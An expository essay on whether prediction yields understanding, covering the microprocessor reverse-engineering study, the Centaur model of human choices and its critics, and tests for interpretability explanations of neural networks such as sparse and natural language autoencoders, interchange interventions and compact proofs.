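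They tried both methods on a small neural network that had evolved to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. When they disabled one neuron and all its connections, the network played about as well as before. But cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. The averaging method, with 1,000 random orders, ranked the same neuron as the most important.

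Disabling parts in combination gives a better ranking. It would probably have corrected some of the errors in the microprocessor experiment, though Fakhar and Hilgetag didn't test it on a chip. But a ranking shows only how much each part contributes. If we learned that a group of transistors contributes 10% to running Donkey Kong, we still wouldn't know that the group adds numbers.

Wang and Kording (2022) later studied the same chip in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They trained a transformer to tell from the activity of two transistors whether the first affects the second. To get the training labels, they changed each transistor in the simulator at many moments and checked which others changed almost immediately. They trained the transformer on one half of the chip while the chip ran Donkey Kong, and tested it on the other half.

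In the first stretch of the recording, only about 300 of the 36,000 pairs were causally linked, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.01, where 1 is perfect. Granger causality scored 0.13 on average, no better than simple correlation, while the transformer scored 0.48. The transformer did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, although it had not been trained on either game.

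So part of the original failure came from weak tools. But the transformer had to learn from a huge number of experiments. It also produces only a list of links, and Jonas and Kording already had the complete wiring diagram. Even a perfect list of causal links would be hard to use, because the links change from moment to moment. Wang and Kording found one transistor that affected hardly anything at one moment and a large part of the chip a little later.

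Other critics say that a microprocessor is the wrong thing to compare with a brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A chip can run any number of programs without changing, whereas a brain's connections change whenever it learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they evolved over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip. In his view, we shouldn't expect methods suited to one to work on the other.

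Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study than a brain, because it has far fewer parts, all of one type, and always does the same thing in the same situation. This is a strong answer to the complaint that the test was too hard, but it doesn't show that the methods fail on brains. For example, comparing activity with brightness may work better in a brain that has a specialised area for vision than in a chip that uses the same adder for everything.

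The difference could also make the brain harder to understand. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know whether a brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules, as a chip can. The microprocessor experiment had a neat answer because engineers had designed the chip that way.

Jonas and Kording suggest that controlling which instructions the chip carried out would have let them study one operation at a time, and that methods that look for hierarchy might have found some. Better theories would have been the most obvious help, because anyone who knows that chips contain adders can search for one. They add that a good guess about the structure would be fairly easy to test. In this respect, the chip is like the generator, whose seed is quick to confirm but would take impossibly long to find. But the range of possible seeds is known in advance,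 whereas people found adders by designing machines that add.

This fits Red's advice to learn about computers by building them. It also suggests that looking inside works much better for someone who already has the right concepts. Neural networks fall between the chip and the brain. Researchers can record and change everything inside them, as with the chip, but they have parts that nobody designed, as the brain does. Researchers have still worked out the algorithms in a few small networks, often using mathematics they already knew.

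## Models that predict human choices and brain activity

Benson-Tilsen wrote about the alien computer because he doubts that studying neurons is the best way to learn how minds work. Researchers can now predict a good deal of what minds and brains do, so they can ask what someone with such a predictor still doesn't know. The best-known predictor is Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments.

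### Ten million choices

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues gathered data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In some experiments people chose between slot machines, and in others they memorised items or sorted objects into categories. The researchers wrote out each person's session in English, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict the choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of new ones, about 0.15% as many.

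Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average log loss, using natural logarithms, was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a collection of specialised models from cognitive science. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the specialised models assigned about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

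The comparison is a little unfair to the older models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, whereas this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone.

Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data (lower is better):

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
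|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game with two-step decisions | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing between slot machines | Three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Law school admission questions | Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Binz and colleagues say that a model that predicts behaviour in many settings is a first step towards a unified theory of the mind. They say the next step is to translate their model, Centaur, into such a theory.

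### Does Centaur use the task or only the earlier choices?

Centaur receives everything a person has done so far in the session. People have habits, such as repeating their last choice, and a model could score well by learning these habits and ignoring the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur could beat the specialised models even with no task in the prompt. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the earlier choices.

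In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. With only the list of earlier choices, it beat them on two. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur ignored the order and again predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

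The test with the letter J is weak evidence for that conclusion. The rest of the prompt showed that the person often pressed other keys, so anyone predicting that person's choices would soon have disregarded the order to press J too. Removing the instructions also leaves most of the information about the task, because the record still describes each tree or slot machine and the points it earned. The result with choices alone is stronger evidence, though Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted significantly better with the full prompt on every task.

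Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader study in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments, and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. If the loss per choice is 0.69 for guessing, 0.49 with the full prompt and 0.59 with a reduced prompt, half of the advantage remains.

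| What the prompt contains | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of details, and minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices and minimal instructions | −0.26 |

On average, then, these models depend heavily on what people saw and were told. The negative numbers mean that the models did worse than guessing, which suggests that missing information wasn't the only problem, since a good predictor without information can still guess. The altered prompts may have lowered accuracy because they were unlike anything in the models' training data, in which case the table exaggerates how much the models rely on the details. The averages also hide differences between tasks. On the two sequential-choice tasks that Xie and Zhu had used, Oh and Gobet's models also kept much of their accuracy when given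 only the choices.

Their results also show that a good score on familiar experiments, like Centaur's, is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new ones. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur there. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the same eight scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and most of the fourteen did worse than the best model with no training on human choices.

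### Letting the model choose for itself

Namazova and colleagues distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole session of choices. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines for 100 trials, and the better machine becomes the worse one after trial 50. The person chooses machine 1 for the first 54 trials and machine 2 for the remaining 46. A rule that predicts with 99% probability that the person will repeat their last choice is wrong only at the switch, and its average log loss is an excellent 0.056. But if the rule makes the choices itself, it switches at random about once in a hundred trials, regardless of what the machines pay.

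They ran Centaur on a task like this, adding its own choices to the prompt instead of a person's. It adapted only weakly when the machines changed, and in some runs it pressed the same button throughout. Llama predicted less accurately but adapted more naturally. The comparison behaviour for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. They used human data for the horizon task, in which people get one or six free choices between two machines. People explore more when they have six choices left, because they can use what they learn, but Centaur showed no such pattern. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

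Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task, and reported that it earned and explored about as much as people. The two research groups looked at different statistics, and a model can match people's average earnings without changing its choices as they do over the course of the game.

A perfect predictor would pass this test. If its probabilities were right after every possible history, sampling choices from them would produce the same mix of sessions that people produce. But Centaur's score covers only histories that people created. When Centaur generates a session itself, each choice goes into the next prompt, so after an odd choice it soon has to continue a session unlike any it was trained on. These failures show that Centaur isn't close to a perfect predictor of people, but they don't settle whether a perfect predictor would understand people.

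Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions make it behave in wildly implausible ways. For example, most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, but a language model's design imposes no such limit. They add that even if Centaur did behave like a person under these changes, it isn't clear what psychologists would have learned.

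### Could a predictor be a theory of the mind?

Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind, because a theory has to propose mechanisms. They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, two computer models that psychologists have built over decades from explicit parts such as memories and rules. No serious theory of this kind allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur's method could fit data showing these patterns as easily as it fits real data, which makes it easy to vary, in Deutsch's terms.

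This is a better objection than a complaint about low scores, because it would apply even if Centaur predicted perfectly. It doesn't rule out a mechanism in Centaur, though, since training may have produced one that nobody has found. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's makers hold that matching people's behaviour is a sign of some deeper likeness to the human mind. It may be a weak sign, since different mechanisms, such as a switch and a counter, can both print 010101.

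Centaur also fails Chaitin's test, which requires a theory to be shorter than the facts it explains. Orr and colleagues count 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, against ten million choices of at most about 5 bits each. That makes the model some 22,000 times as long as the data. (They give the ratio as 14 million, which doesn't follow from their numbers.) Even the parameters added in training take about 1.7 billion bits, over 30 times as many as the choices do. A defender could answer that Llama's parameters also describe much of the world's text, and that many of their bits may be unnecessary. But nobody has shown that Centaur compresses the data from these experiments in Chaitin's sense.

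### Using Centaur to find a theory

Binz and colleagues have a better case for Centaur as a tool. They looked at an experiment in which people decided which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and people knew each expert's reliability, which ranged from 60% to 90%. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more approvals and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

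The researchers measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each adjustable number in a model, so lower scores are better. The suggested rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices were more predictable than the rule's score implied. The researchers then picked out the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert approved of it. For example, someone might choose a product that only the best expert liked over one that only the two worst experts liked. The researchers replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the best expert. The new rule can be stated in one sentence and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

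This method is called scientific regret minimization. It normally needs a large new dataset to train a predictor for each kind of experiment, but Centaur was already available. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) later had a language model revise the rules too. After five rounds, the rules averaged 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. The best score may be slightly too good, because AIC penalizes adjustable parameters but not trying many rules on the same people.

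When Live Science asked Centaur's makers about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, it received no response by the time of publication. The closest thing to a reply to the critics is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September 2026. Some of Centaur's makers worked on it, as did Younes Strittmatter, who had also worked on the critical study by Namazova and colleagues. For 25 rounds, the researchers let language models design experiments, test rival theories on Centaur's simulated choices and rewrite the losing theory. They compared the results with human data from ten experiments only after the last round.

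According to the better of the two final theories, people check a product's features in order of reliability and stop when one difference is large compared with the others. If no difference stands out, they add up all the features, giving more weight to the reliable ones. The theory's predictions of how many people would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points. An older rule, choosing by the most reliable feature that differs, was off by about 33, and another, choosing the product that wins on more features, was off by about 40. Both old rules are easy to beat here because they ignore how large the differences are. Theories the same system had found using those ten human experiments were off by about 13.

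Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can help researchers choose between theories even if it is inaccurate. Suppose 70% of people choose product B and Centaur's figure is 65%. If one theory predicts 80% and another 40%, the first is closer to both figures, so researchers using Centaur would choose the better theory. But if the theories predict 72% and 66%, they would choose the second, which is closer to Centaur's figure but further from the human one. Jagadish and colleagues accept that researchers should switch to human participants once their theories become this similar, or when an experiment differs too much from the training data. Their own task avoided the problems that Namazova and colleagues had found, since nobody received feedback and each choice was independent of the last.

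### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

Other researchers have built models that predict brain activity. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a Stanford podcast, Nicholas Weiler describes how the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias and his team recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*. They then trained a neural network to predict the neurons' activity from the films. The network, which they call a digital twin, can predict how the neurons would respond to films the mice haven't seen. Eric Wang and colleagues, who published the model in 2025, reported that it also worked for unfamiliar kinds of images, such as moving dots and noise patterns.

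A network can give the same responses as the visual cortex by a different calculation, so Weiler goes too far when he calls the twin a digital copy of the algorithm that the cortex appears to run. His guest, the neuroscientist Dan Yamins, is more careful and says there is much debate about what it means for two computations to be similar.

The twin is still useful for experiments, since laboratories can test it for as long as they like, and any number can do so at once. In 2025, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used it to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the mouse's field of view it responds, and compared both with a map of the actual connections between the neurons. Neurons that respond to similar features were more likely to be connected than their physical closeness could explain, but neurons that respond to the same place were not. This finding is about the cortex, and people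 can understand it without knowing how the twin works.

Yamins describes another way an opaque network can help explain the brain. Networks trained only to recognise objects predict activity in visual areas surprisingly well, although their training involved no brain data. He takes this as evidence that those areas are as they are because evolution and learning shaped them for such tasks. A network trained directly on brain recordings may predict better, but it can't support this explanation in the same way, because the experimenters made it match the brain.

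### Does accuracy come at the cost of understanding?

In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that as models of the brain become more accurate, they give scientists less understanding. One of her examples is the decoder, a program that uses activity in the motor cortex to infer how a person intends to move. Engineers use decoders to let paralysed people control a cursor or a robotic arm.

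An early decoder was based on the assumption that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The decoder adds up one arrow per neuron. Each arrow's length is the difference between the neuron's firing rate and its average, and the arrow points in the preferred direction if the rate is above average and in the opposite direction if it is below. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and a person intends to move right at 30 degrees above the horizontal. The firing rates differ from their averages by 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5, and the arrows add up to a movement at 30 degrees.

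The method also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, which scientists now think is false. If we add two more neurons that prefer right, the result drops to about 16 degrees. We can see without calculating that these extra neurons will shift the result to the right, so the model meets de Regt's criterion for an intelligible theory. Later decoders made better use of expectations about how a movement will continue, and the newest use neural networks. They are more accurate, but even their makers find it hard to say how they reach an answer.

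Chirimuuta concludes that understanding the brain can't just be knowing true facts about it, because if it were, the most accurate models should provide the most understanding. She prefers accounts that treat understanding as a skill, or as a benefit that simplified and partly false models often provide. But the early decoder helps us because part of it is roughly true, and we understand it better once we know which assumption is false and what error that causes.

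In the experiment with the four experts, a rule that fits in a sentence matched Centaur's accuracy, which is a counterexample to a general trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. But this was an easy case, since four approvals or rejections for each of two products allow only 256 combinations, while the motor cortex has millions of neurons. Chirimuuta may well be right about phenomena that have no accurate model small enough to understand, but scientists can still use an accurate model and an intelligible one together, as Binz and colleagues did, and Ding and colleagues did with the mouse cortex.

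Whether a predictor is enough therefore depends on what someone wants from it. A paralysed person who wants to move a cursor needs an accurate decoder and may not care how it works. A psychologist can use Centaur to find where a theory fails. Oh and Gobet recommend their own models for this purpose, as estimates of how much of people's behaviour a theory could predict at best, but they say that such models are not themselves theories of the mind.

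Binz and colleagues also hope to look inside Centaur for hypotheses about how people think. They suggest using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few recurring components. They would then have to explain Centaur too, although Centaur, like the microprocessor, is easier to study than a brain. Their findings would be true of people only if people and Centaur make choices in similar ways, so they would still have to test the hypotheses on people.

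## Tests that score explanations of neural networks by prediction

Green could only watch the computer's memory, but researchers can record and change everything inside a network like Centaur, including its parameters, or weights. Even with complete data, they still can't explain how a large language model arrives at most of its answers.

For example, networks can learn to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a prime. Researchers had already explained how similar networks add, using waves of a few frequencies, but they found every frequency in the multiplying networks, which seemed to use a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the extra frequencies to the order in which researchers had analysed the numbers. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. If we keep only remainders after division by 7, the first six powers of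 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, we add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder of 12. If we order the numbers by their exponents, a few frequencies are enough again. Researchers had all the weights from the start, but they hadn't known to order the numbers this way.

Most tests in use score an explanation of a neural network by how well it predicts something about the network. But a copy of the network would predict everything about it without explaining anything, so a good test also needs a way to keep copies and lookup tables from getting the best scores.

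### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm a small transformer uses, so the network is useful for checking the tests against a known answer. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

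The network represents each number as a position on a circle. At frequency k, the number a lies k × a/113 turns from the start. Adding the positions of two numbers and dropping whole turns gives the position of the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. At frequency 14, for example, 60 lies 0.434 of the way round after dropping whole turns, and 70 lies 0.673 of the way round. Together they make 1.106 turns, which ends at 0.106, the position of 17, and 17 is the remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113.

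The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn a and b into the sines and cosines of their positions, at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).
2. Combine these into the position of a + b, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), add up the scores for the five frequencies, and choose the highest.

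The right answer scores 1 at each of the five frequencies, for a total of 5 if they count equally. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but its total is only about 1.4.

We can compare this explanation with a lookup table that lists the network's output for each of the 12,769 pairs. The network itself began as something like a lookup table. It soon got every training pair right, but it failed on most other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to track its growth, and found that it began forming at about pass 1,400, thousands of passes before the network's predictions for new pairs improved much.

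### Predicting when a unit is active

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older model GPT-2 and to test the explanations. GPT-4 read passages that activated a particular neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Then, given only this explanation and some text, it guessed how active the neuron would be on each word. The score measured how closely the guesses followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

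One reason for the low scores is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. If x is the list of activations at one point in a network, a sparse autoencoder rewrites it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations from a large learned dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping the sum close to x and nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers hope that each pattern, or component, stands for one thing, such as mentions of rivers. Someone still has to work out what that thing is, and researchers often score the labels with the same kind of test.

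*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that scores well may fail when the data change. Suppose a component responds to both rivers and chess moves. The label "rivers" gets a perfect score on news articles that never mention chess.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found a more serious failure. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A label can predict a component's activity by describing one of the many patterns in text, whether or not the network uses that pattern.

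In the adding network, the right explanation of a neuron is a formula made of waves at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, such a formula accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activation. A lookup table of the neuron's activations accounts for all of it, so the table scores higher. We could prevent this by building the table from some of the input pairs and testing it on the others, for which it would have no entries. That is a good remedy, though Heap's result shows that success on new inputs isn't enough either.

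### Replacing activations with a reconstruction

In another test, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, let the network continue from there, and measure how much worse it predicts the next word. They often report "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole layer to zero. If the network's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12 with the layer at zero, and is 2.1 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 99% of the loss.

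According to a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, training a language model to a loss of 2.0 takes about six times as much computing power as training one to a loss of 2.1, so this result is further from perfect than it sounds. Critics of the score made this point in 2024. The best result they knew of came from OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million components. With the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The critics guessed that most other autoencoders did worse.

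The one-tenth figure describes the autoencoders of 2024 and may not hold for newer ones. Later work better supports the complaint about the score. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that those with better standard scores weren't reliably more useful in practice. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and cut back its work on autoencoders. Others still find them useful, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

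The adding network passes this test easily. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%, and the network made no new mistakes. When they kept only the parts of those formulas that the algorithm needs, the loss fell by 77%, so the simplified network was better at addition than the original. Whether this counts in favour of the explanation depends on its purpose. The explanation captures what makes the network succeed but leaves out something else the network does, even if that only hinders it.

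A lookup table of activations would leave the loss unchanged, and so would a "dictionary" with one component for each neuron, which repeats the original activations. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by using few components at a time, so their reconstruction scores mean little unless we also know that number.

### Counting bits

One way to penalise lookup tables is to compare explanations by total description length. A table of the adding network's answers takes about 87,000 bits, since each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes 6.8 bits. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" would take a few hundred bits at most.

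That rules out the table, but also the correct explanation, the circle algorithm. The rule for addition is shorter and predicts every answer, though it doesn't describe how this network adds. Including the circle algorithm can shorten the description only if the description must also cover what happens inside the network.

Suppose, then, that we want to describe the activations of all 512 neurons for all 12,769 pairs, about 6.5 million numbers, and record each one with 8 bits. If formulas account for 85% of the variation in every neuron, they save about 1.4 bits per number, assuming that the activations and the errors follow bell curves. The network's own weights, about 227,000 numbers of 32 bits each, reproduce all the activations:

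| Description | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Lookup table of activations | 52 million bits |
| Formulas and the remainder they leave | 43 million bits |
| Copy of the network | 7 million bits |

Even formulas that accounted for 99% of the variation would need about 31 million bits. The copy scores better because it reproduces every tiny irregularity, which would have to be listed separately if we used the formulas. We could record the activations less precisely, but then someone has to decide which details matter. Two-part descriptions raise the same difficulty when people disagree about what is structure and what is noise.

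### Turning explanations into proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy, and measures the length of those proofs. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that work.

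Researchers tried 102 ways to prove performance guarantees for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and checked them on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that small, patternless errors added up. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that shortening a proof usually weakens its guarantee.

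Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the idea to networks that add modulo 59. Nanda and colleagues had found the waves that go into the main layer of neurons and the waves that come out, but hadn't explained how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the layer works like the schoolbook method for the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the sum of the rectangles approximates an integral whose exact value is

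(2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

where k now includes the factor 2π/59. This is the score that the circle algorithm needs for each answer c.

Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes roughly 228 million steps. Using the rectangles, Yip and colleagues could prove an upper bound on the error for every pair at once, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the layer. For the four frequencies in their main network, the bounds ranged from 48% to 70% of the typical size of the integral, far above the real error of 3% to 5%. The proof also covers only one layer's calculation and doesn't show how often the network adds correctly. The researchers repeated the work on 150 more networks, and about two-thirds of the 151 had the neat match of frequencies that the explanation requires.

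Yip and colleagues say that checking every input gives no understanding of how the layer works, so the lookup table should come last, and on this test it does. But a short proof may also give little understanding. If a network's last step caps its output at 100, one line is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 100, but we learn nothing from it about the rest of the network.

These networks also show how predicting outputs can favour the wrong explanation. They use a variant of the circle algorithm called "pizza". The original algorithm, called "clock", adds two turns, whereas pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint's angle is halfway between theirs, so doubling it gives the position of the sum. If the two positions are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre, and the network's confidence in its answer should be much lower.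 Clock does not have this weakness.

When Yip and colleagues fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the network's outputs, clock fit better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for pizza. Inside the network, however, they found that the neurons also carry weaker waves at twice the main frequency, which compensate for errors in the pizza method. In the part of the calculation that contributes most to the result, pizza fits better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for clock.

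### Changing parts of the network

An explanation that says what causes what should also predict what happens when someone interferes. If the circle explanation is right, the adding network should survive the loss of everything except its five frequencies, and fail without them. Nanda and colleagues tested this:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
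| Keep only the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten patterns | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten patterns. A table of the network's answers couldn't have predicted any of these results. But we could make a longer table by trying each change and recording the result, and a copy of the network would predict every result, as the simulator did for the microprocessor.

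A stricter version of the test swaps values between two runs. Suppose we run the network on 60 + 70 and on 10 + 70, then copy the activations that supposedly represent 10 from the second run into the first, replacing those for 60. The explanation predicts that the first run will now output 80. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out formal conditions that an explanation of a network's inner steps should meet, and finds that the circle explanation meets them. It cautions that the check groups together activations that make no difference to what follows, which limits how much it can confirm about the network's internal behaviour.

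### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Passing such tests means less if many rival explanations pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations for a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers without the rest, and found 85. They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could represent. A neuron's activation isn't simply 0 or 1, so someone has to choose a threshold above which it counts as 1. Suppose a neuron adds the two input bits, which gives 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and "and" if the threshold is between 1 and 2. The gates in later layers rule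 out some of these readings, but an average of 536 remained for each circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and searching the network for places where each could be implemented. They found 159 places with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each way of building XOR.

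As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them down to one.

These numbers probably overestimate the problem for networks with harder tasks. Apart from the noise the researchers added, XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Many of the competing explanations also differ only in where they place the same algorithm. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The adding network has 12,769 possible inputs, so an explanation is less likely to match them all by accident, but it also has many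 more neurons and therefore more candidate explanations.

They discuss one possible reply, that it doesn't matter how many explanations pass as long as each lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but not for someone who wants to know which of two incompatible algorithms the network runs, because both get perfect scores on the tests.

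Another response is to tighten the rules for matching an explanation to a network. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed later in 2025 that if the translation between activations and the explanation's variables can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm matches almost any network, even one with random weights that can't do the task. The translation then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. So the test needs a limit on how complicated the translation may be, and researchers don't agree on where to set it.

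### Putting activations into words

The newest of these tests checks whether a plain-English description contains enough information to reconstruct a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at a single point in the text and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from those paragraphs alone.

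The researchers first train both models on summaries of text that Claude has written. They then train the two together, rewarding the writer when the reader's reconstruction is close to the original activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. It rises from about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start to between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end.

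NLAs have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found English translations of foreign prompts paired with answers still in the original language. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from the new description, and used the difference to steer the model. About half the time, it no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

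The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text, such as quotations that don't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust the general themes, especially those that recur from word to word, more than the details. They point out that the reconstruction score doesn't require a description to be readable or true. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly.

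The most worrying result comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, in which Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements:

| Starting summaries | Final score | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

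The scores are nearly the same, although more than 99% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. The first NLA became less truthful during reconstruction training, at the start of which 21% of its claims were plausible. Zhang and Turner suspect that a few true words account for most of the score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached 0.67. False statements may also help if they vary with the text in a regular way. If the writer always says "baking" when the text is about dogs and "sailing" when it is about cats, the reader can learn to reconstruct the activations from those words.

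Training does remove statements that carry no information. When Zhang and Turner added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Their model and dataset were small, and a much larger share of the claims made by Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are true (64% for general themes and 24% for details). But its reconstruction score, 0.61, is lower than either of theirs.

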